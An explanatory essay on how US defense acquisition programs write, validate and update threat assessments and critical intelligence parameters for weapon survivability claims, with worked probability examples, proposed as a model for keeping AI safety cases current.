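# Lifecycle Threat Assessments in US Defense Acquisition as a Model for Keeping AI Safety Cases Current

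## Weapon survivability claims and the threats they assume

A survivability claim is a statement that a weapon system, such as an aircraft, ship or armored vehicle, will withstand enemy attack well enough to do its job. In the United States, these claims arise in the acquisition system, the rules and offices through which the Department of Defense designs, buys, tests and maintains its weapons. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).) Every survivability claim rests on a threat baseline, the agreed description of current and forecast enemy capabilities against which engineers design a system and officials judge it. Enemies change their weapons, so a claim that was sound when engineers first made it can fail even if the system stays the same. Defense programs have routines for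 dealing with this, but people who must argue that an AI system is safe face a similar problem and so far have fewer routines for it.

### From requirement to disposal

A major weapon program starts with a decision that the armed forces need something new. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015) sets out the classic sequence that follows. Analysts compare possible solutions, and at Milestone A officials commit money to particular design concepts and to maturing the technology behind them. They then settle the requirements, ask industry for proposals and, at Milestone B, award the development contract. The award commits the department to one product, with its budget, suppliers and schedule, although in practice officials have to make almost all of those choices before they request proposals. Low-rate production begins at Milestone C, mainly on the evidence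 of tests during development, and the instruction describes this commitment as expensive and hard to reverse. Operational testers then try out early production items before the department decides on full-rate production. Initial operational capability (IOC) is the point at which the first units can use the new system. Years of operation, repair and upgrade follow, and then disposal.

The department replaced the 2015 text in 2020 with a framework of six pathways, one of which aims to prototype or field a system within five years. Large hardware programs still follow the older sequence. An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* describes the same early phases and emphasis on Milestone B under the newer instruction for major capabilities.

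Assumptions about the enemy enter this sequence through the requirements. A key performance parameter (KPP) is a performance requirement considered essential to a weapon program, such as a minimum range for a bomber or a minimum chance of surviving a particular air defense. *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on how programs must use intelligence, requires whoever writes the requirements document to compare the KPPs with the threat. The request for proposals must then turn the requirements into engineering specifications that exceed the threat's own parameters. If analysts forecast that an enemy radar will detect an object of a certain size at a certain distance, the contract may call for an aircraft that reflects less of the radar's signal than that object does, so the forecast is part of the contract before construction begins.

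The 2020 instruction directs programs to orient themselves on the threat at least ten years after initial operational capability (IOC). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the department's major programs now take over twelve years on average to deliver a capability. An analyst who advises a typical program at its start must therefore describe an enemy about twenty-two years in the future. Even then, the ten-year margin may cover only a fraction of the weapon's service. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, and GAO's 2026 assessment still includes entries for its new engines and new radar.

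The 2015 instruction states that stable requirements matter for successful programs, but also that nobody should expect requirements to stay static over a product's life, because knowledge and circumstances change. Both statements are reasonable, and the tension between them is unresolved. A program that rewrites its specifications with every intelligence report will never finish, but without any revision it may deliver a weapon that meets the contract and is designed for a war the enemy no longer intends to fight. GAO's auditors have criticized the habit of fixing all requirements at the outset, which they contrast with the practice of leading companies, where requirements evolve with what developers have demonstrated. Their complaint is mainly about speed and cost, but it also applies to threats, since engineers who can revisit a requirement can update it to address a new threat.

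### Who makes the claim and who supplies the threat

A program manager runs the program office, designs the program and carries out the approved plan. Above the manager, a milestone decision authority has the sole and final say on whether the program moves to its next phase. In 2015, the Pentagon's top acquisition official held this role for the largest programs. Contractors do the engineering and the building. These three parties have the most at stake in the claim that the weapon will survive, and a worse threat would cost them money and delay their work.

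The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence on foreign militaries, supplies most of the description of the enemy. The National Security Agency and the agencies that run and interpret satellite imagery contribute in their own areas. Their central product for a program is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, the authoritative threat assessment for one weapon program or a group of similar ones. The 2020 instruction defines a threat as an adversary's intention and capability to act against US interests, and also counts any strengths, capabilities and objectives that could defeat a mission or make equipment less effective. For survivability, capability matters more than intention, because a government's intentions may change within weeks, while a new missile takes years to build and leaves traces that analysts can follow.

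Testers check the weapon against the enemy the analysts have described. Developmental testers look for design faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. Operational testers ask whether ordinary troops can use the weapon in realistic combat conditions. Testers seldom have the real enemy system, so they test against a threat representation, meaning a model, simulator, surrogate or captured item that stands in for it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is outside the programs, reviews intelligence assessments of how the threat is advancing and judges what they mean for operational tests.

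The Joint Staff oversees requirements for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer. Under the 2020 instruction, the chairman oversees how requirements account for threats and runs the process for ranking the intelligence data that weapons need. For instance, a weapon whose sensors must recognize foreign radars depends on someone having collected those radars' signals, and many programs compete for the same collectors.

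Some of these job titles are changing. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, puts programs under Portfolio Acquisition Executives who can move money and adjust a system's features quickly. The U.S. Air Force (2026) announced in July that it had given its acquisition executives the new title. A November 2025 memorandum also ordered a reform of the joint requirements process, so the Joint Staff's role may not stay as the 2020 text describes it. Programs still need someone to describe the enemy, and an executive who can change a design quickly has, if anything, more use for a prompt warning.

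### What survivability means, in numbers

Survivability is a system's ability to avoid being hit, to withstand a hit and to recover from one. Engineers summarize the avoiding and the withstanding in a one-shot formula, for a single encounter with a single enemy weapon:

P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(kill given hit)

P(hit) is the probability that the enemy weapon hits, and P(kill given hit) is the probability that a hit destroys the system. Their product is the probability that the system is destroyed in the encounter, and P(survive) is one minus that product. In an invented example, if an aircraft has a P(hit) of 0.10 against some missile and a P(kill given hit) of 0.40, its probability of loss is 0.04 and its P(survive) is 0.96.

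An aircraft with a 0.96 probability of surviving one missile encounter has a probability of 0.96^10, or about 0.66, of surviving ten, if the encounters are independent and the odds stay the same. Out of a hundred aircraft that each face ten missiles, the air force should expect to lose about thirty-four. The independence assumption is generous, because damage from one encounter may slow the aircraft in the next, and missile crews can learn from watching aircraft escape.

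The formula also has no term for recovery. A ship that loses power for six hours and then makes it home counts as surviving, although it may have failed in its mission. This is one reason survivability requirements in practice tend to include more than one number.

Both probabilities depend on the threat as well as the aircraft. P(hit) depends on the aircraft's shape, speed and jamming equipment, and on the enemy's radar and the missile's seeker. P(kill given hit) depends on the armor and the warhead. Suppose the enemy detects the aircraft with probability 0.40, fires on a detected aircraft with probability 0.50, and hits with half of the missiles fired. Multiplying these gives the P(hit) of 0.10 used above. Now suppose the enemy fields a better radar, which detects the same aircraft with probability 0.80, and nothing else changes.

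| Invented example | Old radar | New radar |
|---|---|---|
| P(detect) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| P(fire given detection) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(hit given firing) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(hit) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P(kill given hit) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| P(survive), one encounter | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| P(survive), ten encounters | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Although the aircraft itself is unchanged, its probability of surviving one encounter drops by four percentage points, and the expected loss over ten encounters rises from about 34 aircraft in a hundred to about 57.

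If the program had a KPP requiring a P(survive) of at least 0.95 per encounter, the aircraft would meet it against the old radar but not the new one. With P(kill given hit) at 0.40, the aircraft meets the KPP only if P(hit) is at most 0.125, which corresponds to a P(detect) of 0.50 if the other steps are unchanged. Against a radar with a higher P(detect), the aircraft would miss the requirement. Defense programs write down such thresholds in advance as critical intelligence parameters (CIPs), which are levels of enemy capability at which a US system may no longer do its job.

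The claim "this aircraft has a 0.96 chance of surviving an encounter" is incomplete unless it specifies the missile, the radar, their expected performance at some date, and how the crew will fly. Flying low behind a ridge, for example, changes the aircraft's P(detect). The 2020 instruction assigns the last of these conditions to a separate document, the concept of operations, which must describe how troops will use the system and in what environment.

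A designer can leave a margin. If the engineers had aimed for 0.98 against the old radar, the aircraft would have stood at 0.96 after the upgrade and still met its KPP. Looking ten years past IOC is an institutional way to provide such a margin. But a margin adds weight, reduces range or raises cost, and its value depends on the forecast behind it. An enemy can use it up early by improving a radar faster than analysts expected or by switching to a sensor that the designers never considered.

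### Safety cases and external premises

Engineers outside the military make a similar argument when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators have long expected safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil installations, and AI developers and government institutes have begun to adopt the form. A safety case for a chemical works might argue that the tanks rarely leak, that alarms catch most leaks, and that a leak the alarms miss will harm nobody because no one lives within a kilometer. The operator can inspect the tanks and alarms but cannot stop people from moving nearby. The claim that no one lives nearby is an external premise, a statement about the outside world that a safety case or survivability claim relies on and its owner does not control.

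The reasoning in a chemical plant's safety case can still hold after a developer builds houses next door. A leak of the assumed kind would still harm nobody if no one lived within a kilometer, just as an aircraft would still have a 0.96 probability of survival if the enemy had only the old radar. But people who license plants and buy bombers take the premise as given and act on the conclusion that the plant is safe or the bomber will survive. That conclusion stops being true when the premise does, even though the plant and the bomber have not changed.

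Engineers keep careful records of every modified part and repeat their analysis when a modification matters. This works well for faults that begin inside the system, but a new enemy radar can make a survivability claim false without changing any part. Inspecting the system will not catch that failure, and the program's records will look perfect before and after the enemy switches the radar on. Someone therefore has to watch for changes outside the program and know which facts about the outside world it relies on.

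Survivability claims have a further difficulty, which is that an enemy may deliberately try to make their premises false. People who buy houses near a chemical works are not trying to defeat its safety case, but an enemy who learns that a US bomber depends on staying unseen has a strong reason to spend money on detecting it. A successful design can therefore make its own premise fail sooner, which gives the military a reason to treat its external premises as temporary from the start. An AI deployment is more like the bomber when a premise concerns people trying to misuse the system, and more like the chemical works when it concerns circumstances that change for other reasons. A single safety case can easily contain both kinds of premise.

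The department addresses the problem most openly in its cybersecurity rules, perhaps because cyber attackers can change their methods within days. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity for Acquisition Decision Authorities and Program Managers* (2020) places cybersecurity within the survivability KPPs and requires program managers to track hostile activity from the earliest studies until disposal. If a new or previously unaddressed threat emerges as a possible risk, the manager must begin a risk assessment, even if the system has not changed. Programs must also renew their permission to operate at least every three years, and before each grant the manager must review an intelligence assessment of the system's cyber vulnerabilities that is no more than twelve months old.

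## How threat assessments are written, validated and kept current

The Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) directive and instruction on threat support for weapon programs are on a classified network. Public information about the system therefore comes from Pentagon, Joint Staff and service documents that cite those rules and repeat parts of them. These documents are detailed enough to follow a single assessment from the first request to its revision.

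### One assessment from request to revision

Suppose the Air Force starts a program for the invented aircraft described earlier, with a KPP of at least a 0.95 chance of surviving one missile encounter. The program office first needs someone to work with the intelligence agencies. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) advises programs to add an acquisition intelligence analyst to the staff as early as possible, alongside the specialists in finance and contracting. The analyst files a request for intelligence, called a production requirement, in COLISEUM, an online system for sending such requests to the agencies. It then competes with requests from other offices. The department encourages programs to file even when the agencies cannot currently answer, because unmet requests help the agencies argue for more resources.

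Work on the VOLT report begins with a Threat Steering Group, made up of the program's own analyst and members from the program office, the testers, and DIA or the service's intelligence center. The group identifies the KPPs, the system's critical components and the relevant threats, and it reviews or adds critical intelligence parameters (CIPs). For the aircraft, it might name the 0.95 requirement, the radar-absorbing skin and the jammer, and then the enemy's radars and missiles. The analysts will not describe a threat that the group leaves off its list. The list can be short. DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, a set of sample passages for test plans from the Pentagon's operational test office, names anti-ship cruise missiles, guided rockets and munitions, fighters and bombers, GPS jammers, and cyber attack for a program called Sea Shark.

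The group then needs threat modules, reusable assessments that each cover one class of threat. DIA stores them in the Defense Intelligence Threat Library on classified networks. Service intelligence centers write many of them. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026) and the instruction it amends contain the rules for the space center. Each module projects its threat twenty years ahead and is the official defense intelligence position on that topic. If no published intelligence covers a threat, the program's analyst has to request new analysis or collection. Under the Department of Defense's 2025 instruction for the Air Force and Space Force, analysts are also to record these requests in the program's papers and report on their progress.

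Next, the service's intelligence center drafts the report. For the aircraft, this would be the Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center. The drafters combine the relevant modules with text explaining what each means for the program. A module on air defense radars might describe each type's range and how it is likely to change. The program text would add which of those radars the aircraft will encounter, at what altitude and in which years. An engineer needs both, because a radar's performance matters to the design only if the aircraft flies within its range.

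A body outside the program then validates the draft, confirming that it is sound and that officials may rely on it. Which body does this depends on the program's size and on who makes its decisions. A program counts as major if the Secretary of Defense designates it, or if the department expects to spend more than $525 million on its development and testing or more than $3.065 billion on its procurement, in 2020 dollars. DIA validates the VOLT reports for the largest major programs, known as ACAT ID, and for the largest information systems. The Pentagon's top acquisition official makes the decisions on ACAT ID programs unless he or she delegates the job. For smaller programs, the service buying the weapon validates the report, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense acquisition.

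Validation by DIA is more independent than validation by a service, because DIA belongs to no service and does not benefit when, for example, the Air Force gets an aircraft. At the U.S. Space Force, the National Space Intelligence Center (NSIC) both produces assessments and validates them at the service level. Its analysts work outside the program office, which meets the basic condition for independence, but they answer to the same service as the program manager. However, a service center knows its subject best, which is why DIA assigns it the modules, and a reviewer with no connection to the authors might not be able to judge the engineering.

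Finally, the report appears on the program's page in the library, together with its CIPs, which analysts track between revisions. The stated revision interval applies to the modules, and DIA tasks the space center with updating each of its modules at least every two years. When the center revises a radar module, every program that uses it can read the new text, but the passages that explain what the module means for a particular aircraft still reflect the old edition until someone rewrites them. Two years is also twice the twelve-month age limit that the department sets on cyber vulnerability assessments. A program office that opens a module near the end of its cycle is reading a document nearly two years old, based on even older intelligence.

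### Which programs must have a VOLT report

The department requires a VOLT report for every program on the major capability acquisition pathway, which is for large hardware programs, and for any program on the operational test office's oversight list. Each needs its own report. Other programs may share one if they have similar performance attributes, or if their users will employ them in the same way at about the same time. According to AcqNotes, a program's milestone decision authority can waive the report, but the operational test director must also agree if the program is on the oversight list.

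| Program | Threat assessment | Who validates it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest programs, with decisions at Pentagon level | Its own VOLT report | DIA |
| Other large hardware programs | Its own VOLT report, unless waived | The service |
| Programs on the test office's oversight list | Its own VOLT report, unless two officials waive it | DIA or the service, by size |
| Programs on faster pathways | A VOLT report if a producer has time, otherwise a tailored product | Nobody, for a tailored product |

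The last row matters more each year as the department pushes programs onto faster pathways. A tailored product is a threat report that the program's own analyst compiles from finished intelligence, open sources and raw reporting, and no outside body validates it. The Department of Defense defends the practice in its guidebook by saying that such a report is often better than none, and that many program managers accept one while they wait for an intelligence center to finish a formal product. This seems right for a program that would otherwise have to guess at the threat. But a stopgap could become the permanent baseline, because a manager who already has a report has less reason to press for a validated one.

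Under the cyber rules, the stopgap can become official. Program managers on every pathway must use the VOLT report to plan cybersecurity, but a fast program may not have one. In the Air Force, the program's analyst can instead write an adversary cyber threat assessment, which the department accepts as meeting the threat requirement in a cybersecurity strategy. The analyst can strengthen the assessment by sending specific questions to an intelligence center, if the center has time to answer them.

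### What the shared modules replaced

Before the VOLT report, programs relied on the System Threat Assessment Report, which assessed an adversary's ability to neutralize or degrade a weapon under development. Designers, testers and writers of requirements worked from it. According to AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment*, the largest programs got the full report and the next tier got a simpler assessment. The program office ordered the report from an intelligence center once officials had chosen a new weapon as the solution. Services ran their own versions of the process. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Support to Capability Development* (2007) had already replaced an earlier coordinating group with a Threat Steering Group, and under an older edition of the Army's regulation, the service's intelligence chief approved threat documents for major reviews. The move to the VOLT report therefore changed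 the document more than the people and meetings that produced it.

Writing a separate report for each program duplicates threat descriptions. If forty programs each face the same eight classes of threat, their reports contain 320 descriptions, written by different analysts in different years. If an enemy then improves one missile, somebody has to find and correct forty passages, and until they finish, two aircraft meant for the same mission may be designed against different versions of that missile. With shared modules, the centers maintain eight descriptions and forty explanations of what they mean, one for each program, and they correct the missile's description only once. The sample text for Sea Shark cites a threat assessment validated in 2013, so a tester reading it some years later would have had to ask whether the assessment had changed since.

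Programs could draw on shared threat assessments before the VOLT report existed. DIA used to write Capstone Threat Assessments, which projected foreign capabilities twenty years ahead across an area of warfare such as air, land or space. AcqNotes lists them as discontinued. An author could draw on a capstone assessment for a program's report, but that report was a separate document that went out of date independently. The VOLT report contains the shared assessments, so the program and the library can refer to the same text.

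Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the radar module underestimates a radar, every aircraft, missile and drone program that relies on it will make the same error, and comparing their reports won't reveal it. Forty authors working separately would also make mistakes, but some of their reports would disagree, which would prompt people to check. The counterargument is that a shared module gets far more scrutiny than any one program's report could, and that DIA can correct it for everyone. This holds only if the analysts who write the module hear from the programs that use it. The department asks program analysts to send their tailored reports to the centers whose work they used, which helps a little.

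### Why the forecast runs ten years past first use

The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction applies the minimum of ten years past IOC to almost every program document that addresses enemy threats: the acquisition strategy, the comparison of alternatives, the engineering and test plans, and the plan for protecting the program's secrets. Testers therefore have to consider threats over the same period as the designers. Without a shared date, a contractor could build a weapon for the threat of 2045 while testers test it against the threat of 2035, and both could report success.

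The choice of ten years follows from how weapons age. An aircraft that only matches enemy weapons when it enters service soon begins to fall behind, yet operators fly it for decades, and upgrades take years to fund and install. A ten-year margin gives a program time to notice a new threat and modify the aircraft before crews depend on the change. A longer margin would cover more of the aircraft's service life, but analysts would have to describe weapons that foreign engineers have not yet thought of.

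A typical major program takes about twelve years to reach initial operational capability (IOC), and the rule adds a ten-year margin, so the program needs threat forecasts about twenty-two years ahead. The library's modules currently reach only twenty. On these figures, an average program cannot find its target year in the library when it begins, and must wait for the next update or extend the forecast itself. NSIC must prepare forecasts that reach ten years past IOC or match the program's life cycle, so it can fill the gap with tailored work, but this adds to the queue.

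Errors also grow with distance. Take an invented radar whose range against a given aircraft grows by 5% a year, while the analysts forecast 3%. After ten years, the real radar sees 1.21 times as far as the forecast one, and after twenty-two years 1.53 times as far. A radar's range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, which measures how much of the signal the target reflects back. To stay hidden at the same distance, the designers must divide the cross-section by the fourth power of the error:

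- after ten years, 1.21⁴ ≈ 2.2
- after twenty-two years, 1.53⁴ ≈ 5.4

An analyst who is wrong by two percentage points a year therefore leaves the designers short by a factor of more than five. Each update makes the forecast more accurate, but the contractor may already have settled the aircraft's shape, which accounts for much of its radar cross-section.

### Sourcing and confidence

The Director of National Intelligence sets analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and rules for citing sources in Intelligence Community Directive 206. The Department of Defense's 2025 instruction applies both directives to acquisition analysts and to computer models of foreign weapons, which it classes as intelligence products. A simulated missile must therefore have a traceable source, just as a written claim about the missile must. The instruction also requires analysts to show the program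 office how they derived an assessment, especially when it forecasts a threat that does not yet exist.

Under Directive 206, analysts cite the reporting behind their claims and describe the sources, so that a reader can see whether a claim about a radar comes from intercepted signals, a captured component or a single informant. Directive 203 requires them to assess the quality of those sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and say how a judgment has changed since the last one. It also assigns probabilities to words, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. An analyst may think an event very likely but have low confidence in that judgment because the evidence is thin. The directive forbids stating the probability and the confidence level in the same sentence, since readers confuse them.

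Engineers need a single radar range to design against, so the contract states the range without the probability attached to it. This omission matters more when a survivability claim depends on several forecasts. Suppose the aircraft survives only if the enemy's radar, missile and jammer each stay within their forecast limits, and the analysts call each of these outcomes likely, meaning a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them hold is between about 17 and 51 percent. The survivability claim then has roughly even odds at best, even though every judgment in the report can meet the standard.

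The weak assumption here is that the three forecasts are independent. A country that invests heavily in radars probably invests in missiles too, so the forecasts may all hold or all fail. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance that all three hold rises to between 55 and 80 percent, leaving at least a one-in-five chance that the claim fails. Validation shows only that analysts made a forecast properly from the evidence they had, so a validated forecast can still be wrong.

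### Overloaded producers and classified designs

In the department's guidebook, officials call the intelligence agencies that produce the assessments "task-saturated" and say that faster programs will get a VOLT report only if someone is able to write it. They also describe a yearly Joint Staff exercise for ranking data needs as a response to demand that exceeds production capacity. These admissions deserve weight because they come from people who run the system, but none includes a figure for how many assessments are late or missing.

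Even a small shortage of analysts creates a large backlog over time. A center that receives sixty requests a year and can complete fifty will be fifty requests behind after five years, which is a full year's work. Ranking the requests protects the programs at the top, but a low-ranked program may wait indefinitely because new high-ranked requests keep moving ahead of it. The same analysts also do the two-year module updates, so a center that falls behind has to choose between assessing a new program and updating an old baseline.

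Managers have found several partial remedies. Shared VOLT reports reduce the number of documents, tailored products move work to the program offices, and the Department of Defense hopes machine-readable threat data will eventually reduce manual processing. In April 2026, the Space Force ordered NSIC to run a formal framework for planning, ranking and funding its production. NSIC must fund the framework from its existing budget until the framework receives its own full funding in fiscal year 2027. Of these remedies, only the framework adds to a center's capacity, and at first it also uses some of that capacity.

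Classification also limits access to threat information. The threat library runs on two classified networks, so a designer cannot open it without the right clearance, a terminal and a need to know. Some of the most important information is restricted further, and under the 2025 instruction program analysts can see it only if the data's owner approves. The instruction also orders the Air Force's and Space Force's intelligence centers to make their products easy to find at different classification levels, as required. A designer may then get a less detailed version, with a radar's range rounded or the source of the figure missing.

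Pitcher and Andress (2021) complained in *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems*, a Joint Staff briefing, that cyber threat intelligence was "disjointed and insufficient" to justify program managers' plans for fixing weaknesses. Nobody had matched the classified information, such as flaws known to an enemy but not to the manufacturer, to the public information about the hardware and software in US weapons. A manager could therefore suspect a weakness but be unable to show a budget office that an enemy could exploit it. The two officials were promoting their own office's method for setting cyber requirements, and their complaint covers only cyber threats, but it describes a plausible way that good intelligence could fail to inform a decision.

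They work around this by starting with an unclassified projected threat before the formal assessment exists. The sponsor of a new system picks the tier of adversary it will face and the type of mission it will perform, then refines both as the design becomes clear. This is crude, since two adversaries in the same tier may attack in different ways, but it gives every designer something to work with on the first day.

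There are also good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who obtained a threat assessment would learn what US analysts can see and what they have missed. The part about a particular weapon would be more damaging, because it lists the capabilities that would defeat that weapon. An enemy who read the aircraft's report could skip the research and build the radar that the designers fear most. Any rule that gives more designers access to threat data has to be weighed against the risk of helping an enemy make the design's assumptions false.

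### Forecasts that miss and threats that grow

Intelligence forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated foreign weapons programs. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency put the most probable date of the first Soviet atomic bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. A decade later, US officials feared a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, and the Air Force's estimates were among the highest. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the national estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers.

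The missile gap is the usual example of threat inflation, in which people exaggerate an enemy because they gain from doing so. The Air Force stood to gain because it would have operated many of the bombers and missiles bought in response to a Soviet lead. Thin evidence also explains much of the error, since analysts could not see most of the Soviet Union until the satellites arrived. Photographs can quickly expose a biased estimate, but without them a high estimate and a low one may be equally hard to disprove, and analysts can choose the one that serves their interests.

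An acquisition program's interest in how serious a threat appears changes over time. Before Milestone B, a serious threat helps the service win money for a new aircraft. After the contract, the same threat means redesign, delay and a difficult conversation with the decision authority, so the program has reason to hope for a mild assessment. When the aircraft later needs an upgrade, a serious threat becomes useful again. The Department of Defense's 2025 instruction lists as a benefit that updating threats will help programs justify modifications. Analysts also have an incentive to overstate threats, because a missed threat can lead to deaths and end careers, while an exaggerated one mostly wastes money.

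Several safeguards protect against biased analysis. Analysts must follow Directive 203, and the 2025 instruction requires them to report concerns about bias through their chain of command and an ombuds office. A module that serves many programs is harder to slant in favor of one, and DIA has no aircraft program of its own to promote. Protection is weakest for the tailored products, because the analysts who write them take direction from the program manager and nobody outside the program has to validate their work. Relying on finished intelligence limits how far these analysts can stray, but they and the manager still decide which threats are relevant.

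### The Space Force's two certifications

An accurate VOLT report has no effect if nobody uses it. The U.S. Space Force addressed this in 2026, while the Pentagon was ending its old joint requirements system. The service issued an instruction in February, then replaced the instruction's certification section with a memorandum in April. Under the memorandum, the service's intelligence chief certifies every requirement twice, regardless of the program's pathway or classification level.

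The first certification covers the requirement for a whole mission area, before anyone has chosen a satellite or ground station. The intelligence chief certifies that threat intelligence informed the requirement and that the intelligence agencies can support it. The sponsor, the office that wants the capability, should assess the threat at IOC and throughout the requirement's expected life, which goes further than the ten-year minimum. Sponsors should also identify emerging technologies that would seriously degrade the requirement if an enemy fielded them. That list is in effect a set of external premises in reverse, since the plan depends on the enemy not having those technologies.

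The second certification covers the system itself and must come before officials certify the acquisition strategy. The intelligence chief confirms that the strategy uses all available threat intelligence, that the sponsor can get the data the system will need, and that approved CIPs are in place. A Space Threat Steering Group prepares the supporting papers. Unlike the group that starts a VOLT report, it covers every program in the service, and its membership varies with the capability under review.

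This arrangement gives one officer, the intelligence chief, a great deal of authority. The chief oversees NSIC, chairs the steering group, settles disputes about how to interpret finished threat intelligence, and signs both certificates. Two satellite programs therefore cannot easily adopt different readings of the same enemy weapon, but few people outside the service can catch an error made in the chief's office. DIA still validates the tailored assessments of the largest programs, and its staff can join the steering group by invitation.

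The February instruction also required a new validation of a document's intelligence certification when the threat baseline was updated, and a review of the certificate after a CIP breach. The April memorandum replaced the attachment that contained these rules, and the new attachment has no equivalent. The omission may be temporary, since the memorandum expires within a year or when the service rewrites the instruction. NSIC must still update its modules and warn programs of approaching breaches. But unless joint rules require otherwise, a satellite program can now keep its certificate after NSIC has replaced the threat baseline that the intelligence chief relied on when signing it.

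## How a change in the threat triggers a review

A new threat baseline does not by itself reopen a survivability claim, because most of the revisions analysts make to their modules, such as a corrected count of launchers, do not affect whether a particular aircraft survives. Programs therefore identify in advance the few enemy capabilities that would affect survival and ask analysts to watch them. These capabilities are called critical intelligence parameters (CIPs). The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence requires program staff to manage all potential threats but focus on the CIPs.

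### Deriving a CIP from a requirement

A CIP protects a KPP, so the analysis starts with the KPP. Survivability was one of only four KPPs that remained mandatory under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2018). The invented aircraft described earlier has a 0.04 chance of loss in one missile encounter, and its KPP allows 0.05, so the enemy can raise the chance of loss by up to a quarter before the claim fails. That chance is the product of four probabilities, so any one of them can rise by a quarter if the other three stay the same.

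| Invented example | Today | Limit if nothing else changes | What analysts could watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(detect) | 0.40 | 0.50 | The radar's range |
| P(fire given detection) | 0.50 | 0.625 | How quickly crews launch |
| P(hit given firing) | 0.50 | 0.625 | The missile's seeker |
| P(kill given hit) | 0.40 | 0.50 | The warhead |

Engineers still have to convert these limits into CIPs, because the limits describe an encounter and depend on the aircraft as well as the enemy. Analysts cannot observe a probability of detection, but they can observe a radar by recording its signals, photographing its antenna or reading the manufacturer's brochure. The engineers therefore have to work out which radar would raise P(detect) to 0.50. If their simulations point to a radar that can detect an object with a cross-section of 0.1 square meters from 100 kilometers away, the CIP is that range against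 an object of that cross-section. A brochure may instead quote the range against an object of one square meter. Because range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, the equivalent limit is 100 × 10^(1/4), or about 178 kilometers, and analysts can compare the brochure's figure with that.

The number also needs conditions, since a radar's range depends on the target's altitude and any jamming. A good CIP would name a stage of deployment too, because an enemy may exhibit a prototype, equip its first battery three years later and take another ten years to equip the rest. If the prototype counts as a breach, the program may redesign its aircraft to defeat a radar that never enters service, but if only full deployment counts, some crews will face the radar years before anyone declares a breach.

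Analysts rarely know a foreign radar's range exactly. Suppose they estimate 90 kilometers, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20. The chance that the radar already exceeds 100 kilometers is then about 31 percent. Officials who declare a breach only when it is more likely than not would do nothing, while a commander might find that chance of a failed claim unacceptable. It is easier to agree on the required confidence when writing the CIP than after the first alarm, because by then everyone knows which answer will cost the program money.

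### Who writes a CIP and who may change it

Under the Department of the Air Force's 2025 instruction for the Air Force and Space Force, the sponsor of a requirement and the developer of the weapon set each CIP together. In the Air Force, the sponsor is usually the command that will fly the aircraft, and the developer is the command that buys and maintains it. They work with the service's intelligence center and other agencies, and follow their own commands' guidance on method. The sponsor knows what the mission requires, the developer's engineers know which enemy improvements would hurt the aircraft most, and the intelligence analysts know what they can measure. Without the analysts, the other two could easily choose a parameter that nobody can monitor.

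Some CIPs cover more than one program. Under the 2020 instruction, the Pentagon's top acquisition official sets CIPs for portfolios that span more than one military service and submits them to the intelligence agencies for monitoring. A portfolio CIP makes sense for a radar that many aircraft will face, although each aircraft will still fail at its own level of radar performance.

CIPs should also change as the design does. The 2025 instruction makes the developing command responsible for helping them mature with the program. Before a design exists, a CIP can be little more than a type of radar and a rough range. Once engineers have measured a prototype, they can replace the rough figure with a calculated one. Later changes to the aircraft move the limit again. If new armor cuts P(kill given hit) from 0.40 to 0.30, the aircraft can tolerate a P(hit) of about 0.167, up from 0.125, and an unrevised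 CIP will produce false alarms. Wear has the opposite effect. If the radar-absorbing skin deteriorates, a radar that was once harmless can breach the KPP even if the threat has not changed.

A program can reasonably retire a CIP when its sponsor drops the KPP it protects, when the weapon leaves service or when a redesign makes the enemy capability irrelevant. But retiring a CIP ends monitoring of that capability, so it is riskier than it looks. The people who set a CIP are also tempted to loosen it when an enemy is about to pass it, because they would have to pay for a breach and editing a document is much cheaper than upgrading an aircraft. A reviewer can test a proposed change by asking what has changed in the aircraft, its mission or the evidence about it. If only the enemy's radar has improved, there is no good reason to raise the limit.

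### The four monitoring duties

The 2025 instruction gives the two services' intelligence centers four duties toward CIPs:

- continuous monitoring, which depends on resources
- periodic, comprehensive reviews and updates
- forecasts of a breach, "as able," so that programs can adjust before it happens
- notice of a breach

The instruction qualifies both the continuous watch and the forecast, the two duties that give a program time to act. An overloaded center can neglect both and still comply, as long as it carries out its periodic reviews and sends a notice after the enemy has passed the limit. The qualifiers are realistic, given how far demand for analysis exceeds capacity, but they allow a center to drop early warning first when analysts are scarce.

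Monitoring may take less work than one would expect from the number of CIPs. Forty programs with five CIPs each would have two hundred parameters, but if these concern only thirty foreign weapons, analysts need to follow only those thirty and compare what they learn with the two hundred parameters. Software can do most of the comparing if the CIPs are in a common format. The work of forecasting is harder to reduce, because someone has to judge how fast an enemy's engineers will improve a radar and how soon its government will buy it.

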